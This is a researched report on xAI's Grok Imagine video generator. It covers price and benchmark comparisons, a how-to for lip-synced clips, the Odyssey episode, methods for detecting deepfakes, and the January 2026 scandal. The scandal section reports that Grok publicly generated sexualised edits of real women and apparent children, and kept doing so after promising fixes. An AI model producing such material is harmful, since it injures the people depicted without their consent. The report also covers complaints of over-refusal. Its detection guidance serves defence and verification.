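The correlation between the two columns is almost zero. LTX-2.3 had the smallest error but one of the lowest ratings, and voters liked Sora 2 much better even though its error was more than twice as large. A rating is clearly a poor substitute for a lip sync test, although eight models are too few to prove that lip sync has no effect on votes, and the automatic measure has faults.

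### Price and speed at the launch of 1.0

Price was version 1.0's clearest advantage. The Batch reported these prices for developers:

| Model | Price per minute of video | Cost of ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0, with sound | $4.20 | $0.70 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo, without sound | $4.20 | $0.70 |
| Veo 3.1 Preview, with sound | $12.00 | $2.00 |
| Sora 2 Pro, with sound | $30.00 | $5.00 |

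A Sora clip cost seven times as much as a Grok Imagine clip. Grok Imagine's price advantage over Google may have been even greater, because Artificial Analysis listed Veo 3.1 at $24 per minute in June. Google could have raised the price, or the two sources could have used different settings.

Version 1.0's speed was less impressive. According to The Batch, Artificial Analysis measured an average of 110.1 seconds per video. Vidu Q2 (39.1 seconds) and Kling 2.5 Turbo (89.2) were faster, while MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 (167.1) and Sora 2 Pro (448.4) were slower. The Batch didn't give the length of the clips.

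The result for 1.0 is more than six times xAI's own figure of 17 seconds for a ten-second clip. Under its current rules, Artificial Analysis measures the time from sending a request to finishing the video download, including time in the queue, so the longer figure is probably closer to what a user experienced.

Basenor reported that Grok Imagine 1.5 took 20 to 30 seconds to generate a five-second clip at 720p, two to three times as fast as Seedance 2.0. Seedance would then need 40 to 90 seconds, but Magic Hour's table listed it at 35 seconds in April. The claimed advantage is therefore doubtful, although the table didn't give the clip length.

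### The leading models in late 2026

Generating sound no longer sets Grok Imagine apart. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reported in November that buyers now expect video models to generate sound, and that standard clips last 15 to 30 seconds. According to Basenor, Grok Imagine 1.5 generates clips of up to 15 seconds, the low end of that range.

The Arena ranks and ratings below are from 1 December. The Artificial Analysis figures are from late October and cover image-to-video with sound. Arena's costs are medians per video, and where the costs for text-to-video and image-to-video differ, text-to-video is listed first.

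| Model | Arena, text-to-video | Arena, image-to-video | Cost per Arena video | Artificial Analysis, with sound | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 1st, 1,541 | 1st, 1,510 | $0.70 | – | – |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Google) | 2nd, 1,514 | 5th, 1,488 | $1.00 | 4th, 1,132 | $9.12 |
| Kling 4.0 | 4th, 1,505 | 2nd, 1,498 | $1.54 | – | – |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | 5th, 1,487 | 11th, 1,453 | $0.96 / $1.12 | 9th, 1,067 | $15.00 |
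| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 6th, 1,487 | 4th, 1,495 | $2.31 | 3rd, 1,138 | $34.12 |
| Wan 3.0 (Alibaba) | 8th, 1,476 | 6th, 1,483 | $2.00 | 5th, 1,127 | $12.00 |
| MiniMax H3 | 11th, 1,456 | 3rd, 1,495 | $0.80 / $1.30 | 1st, 1,140 | $4.80 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 15th, 1,364 | – | $3.20 | 13th, 1,028 | $24.00 |

Every model rated in the Artificial Analysis column generates sound with its video. The top seven models on that board were too close to rank with confidence, but all were clearly ahead of Grok Imagine 1.5. Seedance 2.5's 71-point lead over Grok Imagine 1.5 predicts that 60 percent of voters would prefer Seedance.

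Grok Imagine has also lost much of its price advantage. Version 1.5 cost $8.40 per minute in August, twice as much as 1.0, and $15 in October. The $15 price is probably for 1080p video, since Artificial Analysis uses that resolution where a developer offers it. The $8.40 price may still apply at 720p. Arena's median price of $1.12 per image-to-video clip is exactly the price of eight seconds at that rate.

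Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, by contrast, took first place on both Arena boards on 5 November and became 30 percent cheaper, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. That matches the drop from $1.00 to $0.70 per video. Since Google's model scores higher and costs less, these rankings alone give little reason to pay for 1.5. Version 1.0, at $0.56 per video, remains a better bargain because no cheaper model with cost data on Arena had a higher rating.

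Grok Imagine was closer to its rivals in a separate Chinese test. Version 1.5 scored 65.79 points in SuperCLUE's image-to-video ranking of 23 October, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). MiniMax H3 led with 71.46, followed by Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 67.38 and Wan 3.0 with 66.63. Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63. SuperCLUE treats models within one point of each other as tied, which puts Grok Imagine 1.5 level with Wan 3.0, but the ranking includes foreign models only for reference.

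Some of that difference from the arenas comes from refusals. SuperCLUE gives zero points when a model can't complete a task because of limits on clip length, content or the use of real people. 快科技 names Seedance 2.5 and Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash among the affected models, but not Grok Imagine. A model that animates more kinds of photograph can therefore score higher without making better videos. The reported results combine basic and applied abilities and include no score for speech.

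### Direct comparisons of speech

No known independent comparison of lip sync includes Grok Imagine. AVGen-Bench left it out, and *VABench* doesn't list it in its results for speech clarity. In that test, Veo 3 scored 2.55, Wan 2.5 scored 2.40 and Sora 2 scored 2.37. Silent video models paired with a separate sound program scored between 1.88 and 2.22. All of these models date from 2025.

DoNews's November comparison of Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0 also left out Grok Imagine. It covered how well the models followed instructions and preserved reference material, how fast they were and how many attempts they needed. These criteria are useful to buyers, but a model could do well on all of them and still have poor lip sync.

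Artificial Analysis' "Dialogue & Lip Sync" category could fill the gap. Its prompts include conversations between several speakers and scenes that mix a voice-over with visible speech. The company publishes a ranking for a category once it has enough votes, but no result for Grok Imagine is known. Evaluators see a short hint about the ability each prompt is meant to test, but they choose the clip they prefer overall, so one with a handsome face and a good voice could still beat one with more accurate lip movements.

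## Making a talking clip and joining clips into a film

A paying user can make a ten-second talking clip with Grok Imagine in a few minutes, and most of the steps already existed in April 2026. Each attempt costs between 20 cents and $2.50, depending on the model and resolution. A film takes far more work because the model generates at most 15 seconds at a time. Someone has to join many clips in which the voice, face and room all match.

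### Choosing a model and a first frame

Suppose a museum wants a guide to face the camera and say, "Good morning. The museum opens at ten, and the first tour starts at half past. Please leave large bags in the lockers beside the door." The steps below follow xAI's instructions for developers as of 13 November 2026. The apps offer many of the same features, but access to some has depended on the user's subscription.

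The museum first has to choose a model. xAI's *Image & Video Overview* lists version 1.5 from 8 cents per second and a new, cheaper model, 1.5 Lite, from 2 cents. The original model, `grok-imagine-video`, is still available. In *Video Generation*, xAI promises lip-synced speech for 1.5 and 1.5 Lite but not for the original. It recommends Lite for simple videos but doesn't compare its speech with that of the full model. Version 1.5 is the safer choice for a close-up of someone talking, and it is the only model for which xAI documents preset voices.

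The user next decides whether to start from text or an image. With text alone, 1.5 makes a still first, but xAI doesn't return it, so the user can't check the face before paying for the video. Making the still separately is cheaper. An image from Image 2.0 costs 4 cents, so the museum could reject 20 faces for 80 cents. xAI charges another cent to use an image in a video, and ten seconds of 720p video cost $1.40.

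A good starting image shows a large, sharp face turned towards the camera, with nothing in front of the mouth. It should already have the right aspect ratio, because a video made from an image keeps the image's proportions and ignores the aspect ratio setting. Videos made from text default to widescreen (16:9), and a clip for phones needs 9:16.

Two other defaults can spoil a talking clip. The default length is eight seconds, which is too short for the guide's line, but users can choose any length from one to 15 seconds. The default resolution is 480p, which is cheap but leaves few pixels for the mouth. 720p gives it more than twice as many, and 1080p is also available for clips that start from text or a single image.

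### Writing the line and choosing a take

People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a ten-second clip has room for about 25 words. The guide's line has exactly 25, which leaves no time for a breath or a smile. The museum could drop "Good morning" to save almost a second, or make the clip 11 or 12 seconds long.

The prompt should give the exact words in quotation marks and make clear who speaks them. It might read: "A museum guide in a green jacket stands in a quiet entrance hall, facing the camera in a medium close-up. She says in a calm voice: '…' When she has finished, she closes her mouth and smiles. No music." Without the last two sentences, the model might fill the remaining time with more speech or music.

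To control the voice, the user can pick one from the list that xAI also uses for its text-to-speech service. Tech Dev Notes recorded that a request can include up to three of these voices, each with a numbered tag that the user puts beside the right character in the prompt. The voices cost nothing extra but limit the video to 720p. Tech Dev Notes found that by early August xAI had made the preset voices generally available but allowed users' own recordings only for trusted partners on request. So the museum's real guide can't simply upload a voice sample, even though xAI has let developers clone voices for its text-to-speech service since May.

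The user should then request several takes at once, without changing anything between them. xAI supports simultaneous requests and warns that each one may need up to several minutes. The links to the finished videos are temporary, so it is sensible to download every take before judging any.

A take fails if the guide says the wrong words or the clip ends before she finishes speaking. If it passes, the user can watch it once at normal speed and then check the b, m and p sounds frame by frame. The museum's line has eight of these sounds, so it's a fairly demanding test. If the only fault is a constant delay, the take may still be usable once someone shifts the sound.

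### Editing and extending a take

Changes to the picture are riskier. Grok Imagine can edit an existing video from a written instruction, but only with the original model, at up to 720p and for clips of up to 8.7 seconds, so the museum's ten-second clip is too long. xAI's *Video Editing* advises users to specify what must stay the same. Its sample prompt is to turn a woman's dress red and leave her face, hands, pose and background unchanged. For a talking clip, the prompt should also say to keep the mouth movements and voice unchanged, and someone should check the lip sync afterwards. It will often be safer to change the jacket in the still image and generate the video again.

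Extending a clip has a similar drawback, because only the original model can do it. According to xAI's *Video Extension* (2026), the user supplies a video of two to 15 seconds and describes what happens next, and the program adds two to ten seconds after the last frame. In xAI's example, version 1.5 makes a video of a cat and the original model extends it. The change of model hardly matters for a cat, but if a guide starts a second sentence where the extension begins, the lip sync might be noticeably worse in the second half.

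### What was possible in April

Developers could already do most of this in April. TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok Imagine API for text to video and editing tools* described clips of one to 15 seconds, two resolutions and video editing at the January launch. Scenario's *xAI* (2026), a reseller's list of the xAI tools it offered, includes generating, editing and extending. It is dated 9 April, the day Musk posted his talking clip. The surviving xAI document closest to that date is the company's *Video Overview* of 6 May.

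| Step | November 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start from text or an image | Yes | Yes |
| Clip length | 1–15 s | 1–15 s |
| Resolution | 480p, 720p, 1080p | 480p, 720p |
| Write dialogue in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Supply reference images of people and places | Up to 14 | In the instructions by 6 May |
| Choose preset voices | Up to 3 | No |
| Fix the last frame or frames in the middle | Yes, with 1.5 | No |
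| Request many takes at once | Yes | Yes |
| Edit a finished clip | Up to 8.7 s | Yes |
| Extend a finished clip | By 2–10 s | Yes |

Whoever made the 9 April clip could therefore have used xAI's tools to generate a dozen takes, extend the best one and edit the result. The main thing missing was control over the voice, since a user could describe a voice in the prompt but had no way to get the same one twice.

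### What goes wrong and what to change

An overlong script is the easiest mistake to make. If the museum adds a sentence about the café and the line grows to 40 words, it takes 16 seconds at a normal pace. To fit it into ten seconds, the guide would have to speak at 240 words a minute, and if every sound shrinks equally, a lip closure that normally lasts two frames would last only one and a quarter. The model may also stop mid-sentence. Atlas Cloud's *Image to Video* rates version 1.5 as less precise than Google's Veo 3.1 when there is a lot of dialogue. Atlas Cloud sells access to such models and gives no measurements, but one would expect dense dialogue to cause trouble.

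The maximum clip length of 15 seconds fits 37 words, so a 40-word script has to be shortened or split. It is best to split it between sentences, into two eight-second clips of about 20 words each. Changing the camera angle at the join, for example from a medium shot to a close-up, makes small differences in the face less obvious.

With two people in the picture, the model may give a line to the wrong person or move both mouths at once. Describing each person's visible features helps more than using names, because the picture doesn't show who "Anna" is. For example, a prompt could say, "The woman in the green jacket, on the left, asks: 'Where are the lockers?' The man with the grey beard listens with his mouth closed. Then he answers: 'Beside the door.'" If their voices get mixed up, you can give each person a preset voice.

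Giving times in the prompt may also help. The vendor fal, which offers xAI's model, shows a sample prompt for an advert in which a woman speaks in a medium shot for five seconds and the camera moves in during the next five. A prompt for a conversation could give each speaker a few seconds in the same way. The sample comes from a sales page, so it isn't evidence of how closely the model follows the times. If two or three takes fail, the surest remedy is to make the conversation as two clips with one face in each, so that there is no second mouth to move by mistake.

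When the guide turns to point at the lockers behind her, her lips are hidden and bad timing does no harm, but the model has to draw her face again when she turns back. The new face may look slightly different, or its mouth may start moving at the wrong point in the sentence. The simplest fix is for her to finish speaking before she turns away. If she has to speak during the turn, the clip can end while her back is to the camera, and the rest of the line can continue as a voice-over.

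Version 1.5 can also fix up to four still images at chosen moments inside a clip, in addition to the first and last frames. A front view of the guide placed just after the turn supplies her face where the model would otherwise have to generate it without a reference. The image should go in a pause and show her mouth closed, because a picture of her saying "oh" will look wrong if the sound at that moment is an m. The images can't be used to time the lip movements, because users can place them only at thirds of a second, which is every eight frames at 24 frames per second, and the lips close for only about two frames.

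### What a usable clip costs

The price depends on how many takes fail. If $c$ is the price per second, $s$ is the length in seconds and $p$ is the share of takes that are usable, a good clip costs on average:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{c\,s}{p}$$

At $4.20 a minute, a ten-second take costs $0.70. If one take in three is usable, each usable take costs $2.10 on average. That rate is an assumption and may be too optimistic for a difficult scene. If only one take in ten is usable, the average rises to $7.

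Reported prices differ, so anyone budgeting should check the current rate first. StreamingMeme's *xAI launches Grok Video 1.5 at 86% lower price than Sora* (2026) lists version 1.5 at both $4.20 a minute and 14 cents a second at the same resolution, but 14 cents a second is $8.40 a minute. The price list in xAI's *grok-imagine-video* shows that $4.20 a minute is the original model's rate.

| Model and resolution | Price per second | One 10-second take | One good clip, if one take in three is usable |
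|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Lite, lowest price | $0.02 | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| Original model, 480p | $0.05 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Original model, 720p | $0.07 | $0.70 | $2.10 |
| 1.5, 480p | $0.08 | $0.80 | $2.40 |
| 1.5, 720p | $0.14 | $1.40 | $4.20 |
| 1.5, 1080p | $0.25 | $2.50 | $7.50 |

These figures leave out the starting image, which adds a cent or less. They are averages, and a clip may need many more attempts. If one take in three is usable, the chance that three takes all fail is $(2/3)^3$, or 30 percent. Six takes give a 91 percent chance of at least one good clip, so a cautious budget for one clip from 1.5 at 720p is $8.40 rather than $4.20.

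The simplest way to save money is to test the wording at 480p. A draft shows whether the line fits and whether the right person speaks it. But the later 720p request starts from new noise and produces a new take, so a good draft doesn't guarantee a good final version.

### Why joined clips don't match

A seven-minute film needs at least 28 clips of 15 seconds. The real number is usually much higher, because shots rarely last 15 seconds. If its shots average five seconds, the film would need 84 clips.

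Each clip has to work on its own and match the clips around it. If every join has a 95 percent chance of looking and sounding right, the chance that all 27 joins in a 28-clip film work is $0.95^{27}$, or about 25 percent. The editor can replace clips that don't fit, but each replacement must match the clips on both sides.

The mismatches arise because a prompt describes far less than a viewer notices. Thousands of voices and faces fit the words "a calm woman in her forties", and a model that starts again from noise for each clip is unlikely to produce the same ones twice. Lighting can jump from morning to afternoon mid-sentence. Room sound is easy to forget, but if an air conditioner hums in one clip and not in the next, the audience hears the cut even when the picture matches.

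A user can try to avoid these problems by repeatedly extending one clip. The April change made extensions draw on the original prompt and clip, which should help with the voice because a single last frame has no sound. But each new part still builds on the faults of the one before, so a slightly wrong nose in the second part is copied into the third.

Length is another limit. A user can extend a 15-second clip to 25 seconds, but the result is too long to extend again, so the user would have to save its last part as a separate clip and extend that.

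For longer scenes, it is better to go back to the same stills each time. WaveSpeedAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Image to Video API* lists storyboard frames among the suitable starting images for version 1.5. A film-maker could prepare a frame for each shot, animate each frame and join the clips. A bad clip then doesn't affect the later ones, and the film-maker can compare all the faces side by side before paying for any video.

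xAI's own answer to drift is the references it added to version 1.5 in July. The user supplies pictures of the character and the room along with a voice. In xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026), the company promised "the same face and the same voice in every scene" and allowed seven references per video. The limit has since risen to 14 images and three voices. xAI showed examples but gave no measurement of how often the face or voice really holds. A fixed voice can also still sound cheerful in one clip and tired in the next, so the prompts need to describe the mood consistently.

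References don't fix room sound. The simplest remedy is to ask for a quiet room without music in every prompt, then lay one continuous background recording under the whole scene. For shots without speech, the user can request silent video and add all the sound later.

At 720p, 28 clips from version 1.5 cost $58.80 if every take is good, and $176.40 if one in three is. If only half of the good takes match the clips before and after them, the cost doubles to $352.80. That is still very little for seven minutes of film, but someone has to watch and compare about 170 takes.

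### The Odyssey episode

xAI has tried to make a film of this kind itself. In July 2026 Musk promised that Grok Imagine would produce a full-length, "historically accurate" film of the *Odyssey* before the end of the year. Musk had criticised Christopher Nolan's film of the same story. In late October Grok's account released seven minutes, labelled "Episode 1 of our Odyssey series", according to Cole (2026), in *Elon Musk Grok Imagine Odyssey release seven minutes of Episode 1*. If a full-length film is two hours, that is about six percent of it.

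People did much of the work on the episode. Loupia (2026), in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée*, reports that the director Dev Walker and Wonder Studios edited it together from images generated by Grok Imagine. Clips last 15 seconds at most, so seven minutes of film meant choosing, trimming and matching at least 28 of them, and probably far more. The result therefore depends on the editors' skill as well as the model's capabilities, and an ordinary user shouldn't expect the same from a single prompt.

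The price of generating video is unlikely to be why the episode is so short. A two-hour film needs 480 clips of 15 seconds, which cost about $1,000 at the public rate for 720p, or $6,000 if only one take in six is usable. xAI doesn't have to pay that rate. The episode is more likely short because it is hard to match hundreds of clips and tell a story with them, though xAI may also have decided that a series would attract more attention.

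Reviewers disliked the episode. Anthony Ha of TechCrunch, whom Cole quotes, kept checking how much time was left before it was half over, and would have pressed "skip" if it had been a scene in a video game. Better lip sync wouldn't fix these complaints, because they are about boredom.

Criticism of the picture was more specific. 环球网 relayed a Mashable review that found the teeth unnaturally perfect, the hair almost like water and the skin strangely blurred, which it attributed to the model's poor handling of light and perspective. Textures also appeared suddenly in the background, a continuity fault that can occur within a single clip. Only the remark about teeth concerns the mouth, and it is about appearance rather than timing.

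Cole noted that the narrator seems to have a British accent and that nobody speaks ancient Greek, even though the film was supposed to be historically accurate. Keeping a narrator off screen makes production easier because there are no lips to match, and one voice can run across many cuts and hide changes in the background sound. None of the reported criticism is about mistimed lip movements or a character's voice changing. This could mean that the lip sync was good, that the episode showed little speech on screen, or that the reviewers had bigger complaints.

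Independent praise for the episode is hard to find. The favourable responses come from people with an interest in it, including Musk, who shared it. In June xAI had called an earlier *Odyssey* trailer by David Thompson "worthy of the big screen" and said he made it entirely with Grok Imagine 1.5. A trailer is easier to make than an episode because it can jump between places and characters every few seconds, and viewers don't expect the shots to match.

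## Recognising synthetic talking videos and protecting the people they imitate

A talking clip now costs a few dollars to make, so a familiar face with a matching voice no longer shows that the person said the words. The most reliable way to check a clip is to trace where it came from, because better lip sync removes the mouth errors that used to reveal fakes. People spot fake videos only slightly more often than chance, and automatic detectors often fail on videos from generators they weren't trained on. New laws cover nude and sexually explicit deepfakes but give much less protection to people whose likeness is used to say something false.

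### How to check a suspicious clip

Suppose a clip in a group chat shows a city's mayor telling residents not to drink the tap water. This order puts the quick and reliable checks first:

1. Find the original post. Search for a distinctive sentence from the speech, or run a still frame through a reverse image search, and look for the oldest copy. The account and the text around the clip often settle the matter, and copies usually lose both.
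2. Look for a label or watermark, such as a platform's notice, a logo in a corner or a credit in the caption. A label is good evidence of AI, although someone could also put a false one on real footage to discredit it. A missing label means very little.
3. Read the provenance data, the information attached to a file that records how it was made. Use the original file if possible, because a screen recording is a new file with no such record.
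4. Seek independent footage. If the mayor spoke at a press conference, other people should have filmed it from other angles. The water company can also confirm or deny the warning, which matters more than who announced it.
5. Study the mouth, face and sound last.

Musk's clip of 9 April shows why the first step matters. He credited it to Grok Imagine in his previous post, so anyone who received only the clip did not get the credit with it.

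Checking the picture comes last because a viewer who expects a fake will find something odd in almost any phone video. Compression smears skin and blurs teeth in real footage too. A genuine video can also mislead, for example if someone reposts a mayor's warning from five years ago as today's news.

### What marks a file can carry

The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Google Cloud describes C2PA's "Content Credentials" as signed records of a file's origin and later changes. The program that saves a video writes the record, calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs both with a secret key. A checking tool later recalculates the fingerprint and reports a mismatch if someone has altered a frame. The tool can't check a video whose record is missing.

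A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. It may be a visible logo or, like Google's SynthID, a faint pattern that only a matching detector can find. OpenAI uses both watermarks and metadata for images, because metadata can hold more detail but platforms, editing programs and file conversions sometimes remove it.

| Mark | After someone downloads and reposts the clip | In a screen recording |
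|---|---|---|
| Caption or platform label | Usually lost | Lost unless it was on screen |
| Visible logo | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| Provenance data | Often lost | Lost |
| Invisible watermark | Usually survives | May survive |

Even intact marks can conflict. A picture's signed record may credit a human author while its watermark identifies it as AI-made, and each can pass its own check. The signature guarantees only that nobody has changed the record since signing, so the record may have been wrong from the start.

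Companies' claims about marking also need checking against real files. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said that all Sora videos contained C2PA data. But *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a user who tested Sora 2 videos with the official checking tool and found no C2PA data, although the videos had a visible watermark. One user's test can't show how common the problem was, or whether OpenAI later fixed it.

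OpenAI has previewed a public checking tool that looks for both kinds of mark, but only in images from its own products, so it couldn't check the mayor's video. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* adds that many other AI tools have little incentive to mark their output.

It is unclear how consistently xAI marks Grok Imagine's videos. xAI's *Image & Video Overview* says generated media goes through a content policy review, but it doesn't mention watermarks or provenance data. In a comparison, the marketing firm Neil Patel lists Grok as having only "partial watermarking" by an unknown technology. The comparison is a weak source, and "partial" could mean that only some products, subscribers or file types get watermarks. A clip without a mark could therefore still come from Grok Imagine.

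Musk's April video had no caption labelling it as AI, and the known accounts of it don't mention a watermark or a notice from X. The original file may have contained a mark that viewers couldn't see.

### Lips that stay open on "p", "b" and "m"

Some detectors look for mismatches between speech sounds (phonemes) and mouth shapes (visemes). *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2020) focuses on b, m and p, the sounds made with closed lips. Its method uses a transcript to find when each of these sounds occurs, then checks the nearby frames for closed lips. A person can check the frames by eye, or a program can measure the brightness across the mouth or use a small neural network.

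A longer speech gives a fake more chances to fail. If a generator visibly misses a share $q$ of the closures, and a clip contains $n$ of them, the chance of at least one visible error is:

$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

This assumes that the errors are independent. The museum guide's line from the previous section has eight such sounds. With invented error rates, the effect of better lip sync looks like this:

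| Clip | Closures that look wrong | Chance of at least one error in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Older generator | 30% | 94% |
| Improved generator | 3% | 22% |
| Real footage with some blur or missing frames | 2% | 15% |

An error, such as an open mouth on a "p", is about six times as likely in the older fake as in real footage, but only one and a half times as likely in the improved one. Finding such an error is therefore only weak evidence that a video is an improved fake. If speech in Grok Imagine 1.5 is "better synced", as xAI says, this test should be less useful for 1.5 than for 1.0.

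Real videos can fail the test for innocent reasons. A dubbed film will fail it repeatedly, and so will a recording whose sound lags behind the picture.

SyncNet is a poor detector of synthetic videos because many lip sync systems now score higher on it than real footage does. Treating a low score as a sign of forgery would miss the best fakes and wrongly flag some real videos of people who mumble.

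Another method compares a clip with the habits of the person it shows, such as how they tilt their head when they stress a word. This can work even when the lip sync is perfect, but it needs a lot of genuine footage, so it suits presidents and film stars better than private people who have few videos online.

### How often people and detectors are right

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with a total of 86,155 participants. People judged videos correctly about 57 percent of the time, with a plausible range of 48 to 67 percent, so they may have done no better than guessing. Many of the fakes in these papers were made with older programs, and fakes from current programs are probably harder to spot.

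Viewers can't reliably spot a fake by its voice either. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time.

In 2025 iProov, a company that sells identity checks, tested 2,000 people in Britain and the United States and reported that only 0.1 percent classified every image and video correctly. A perfect score is a harsh standard, since someone who judges each item correctly 60 percent of the time would get everything right on a ten-item test in only 0.6 percent of attempts. iProov also has a commercial interest in showing that people fail. Its more useful result is that participants were 36 percent less likely to identify a fake video than a fake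 image.

Automatic detectors are much more accurate on videos that resemble their training data. *Lips Are Lying* (Liu, She and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that checks for timing mismatches between the lips and the sound. Its average accuracy was over 95 percent on the group's own tests and up to about 90 percent on video calls. The fakes came from lip sync programs of the Wav2Lip generation, several years older than Grok Imagine.

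*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated online in 2024, in 52 languages. It measures detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real item, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC of open-source video detectors was 50 percent lower than on earlier benchmarks, enough to bring a nearly perfect detector down to guessing. The best commercial video detector was right about 78 percent of the time.

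Fine-tuning on the new material improved the open-source detectors, so part of the problem was that the fakes were unfamiliar. But detectors need continual retraining because each new generator makes different errors. The 2024 collection predates Grok Imagine, and no detection rate for Grok Imagine's talking clips seems to have been published.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of fakes, wrongly flags 10 percent of real clips, and one clip in 20 is fake. The chance that a flagged clip really is fake is:

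$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}=0.32$$

About two thirds of the alarms are false. A newsroom can use such a detector to decide which clips to investigate first, but shouldn't publish an accusation based on its alarms.

### The sexual deepfake scandal of January 2026

In May 2025, cases surfaced of people using Grok to edit photos of women so that they appeared in bikinis or lingerie. By late December this had become a trend on X. Users replied to a photo with a request for a bikini, transparent clothes or a sexual pose, and Grok posted the altered picture publicly. Some of these pictures showed children. The separate Grok app and website produced more explicit material, including videos. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that ordinary photos from the internet were enough, so people couldn't protect themselves by never taking intimate pictures.

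The best-known estimate of scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of some 4.6 million that Grok's account posted in 11 days. It judged that 101 of them were sexualised images of apparent children:

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000}\times4{,}600{,}000\approx23{,}000$$

Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the finding by citing "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is a central estimate, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

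The same sample implied about three million sexualised images in total, or roughly 270,000 a day. A separate count over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January gave 6,700 an hour, or about 160,000 a day. The periods and definitions differ, but the estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Both cover only images on X and exclude those users made privately in the app.

xAI responded in stages. On 9 January it limited image replies on X to paying users. On 14 January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, called X's measures "a welcome development" but kept its new investigation open. By 19 March Grok Imagine was available only to paying subscribers in the app and on the website.

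These measures didn't end the problem. In a February test, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the person hadn't consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated this finding in October. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the platform.

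Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and restored access on 1 February. Malaysia blocked it on 11 January and restored access on 23 January, after X announced further safeguards. The Philippines blocked it from 16 to 21 January. xAI launched Grok Imagine 1.0, with better video and sound, the day after Indonesia lifted its ban. eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) covered the new model and the scandal together.

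### Too little moderation, or too much

X argued that users are responsible for what they request. It said it removes illegal content, suspends accounts, and treats anyone who asks Grok for illegal material like someone who uploads it. Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Critics had made a broader charge, since many of the reported images showed children in bikinis or transparent clothing. According to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026), Musk also accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech.

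Critics blame the company's design choices. Citing press reports on internal documents, Vergnolle says Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. In one of its own risk reports, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The staffing and risk rating support the charge of neglect but don't establish the motive.

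Some users complain instead that Grok blocks harmless videos. WeShop AI, a vendor that writes about such blocks, defends moderation as part of the product and notes that xAI's rules restrict sexual content involving people, breaches of privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards. WeShop AI doesn't measure how many blocked requests were harmless. 快科技 didn't name Grok Imagine among the models that lost points for refusals or other limits in the SuperCLUE test, so Grok's filters may be looser than some competitors'.

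Both complaints can be true, because the same filter can block harmless requests and let harmful videos through. xAI's figure of 1.245 billion videos in 30 days comes to about 41 million a day. At that volume, a filter that wrongly blocked 2 percent of requests would do so about 800,000 times a day. If one video in 10,000 were harmful and got through, that would be about 4,000 a day.

xAI's limit on uploaded voices is a more targeted safeguard, which should make it harder to combine a person's image with their real voice without consent. The video-tool seller invideo attributes the limit to earlier criticism of Grok Imagine's moderation, but gives no evidence for this.

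### Where the investigations and lawsuits stand

Ofcom's case against X is still open, almost eleven months after it began. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without age checks could open pornography on X, but the company fixed this, and it wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply before making a final one. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

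| Authority or claimant | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | Illegal content on X | Open, no findings; next update due by the end of 2026 |
| European Commission | X's duties under the Digital Services Act | Undecided on 3 December |
| UK and Irish data protection authorities | Use of personal data | Both opened cases in February; no known decision |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Privacy law | Found a violation in June |
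| Paris prosecutors | Sexual deepfakes and other matters | Searched X's offices in February; Musk missed a hearing in April |
| Ashley St. Clair, mother of one of Musk's children | Explicit images of her | Sued in New York in January; no known judgment |
| Three teenagers from Tennessee | Child abuse images made from their photos | Sued in California in March; no known judgment |
| City of Baltimore | Consumer protection | Sued in March; no known judgment |
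| Jess Asato, British MP | Private information and data protection | Sued in June; no known judgment |

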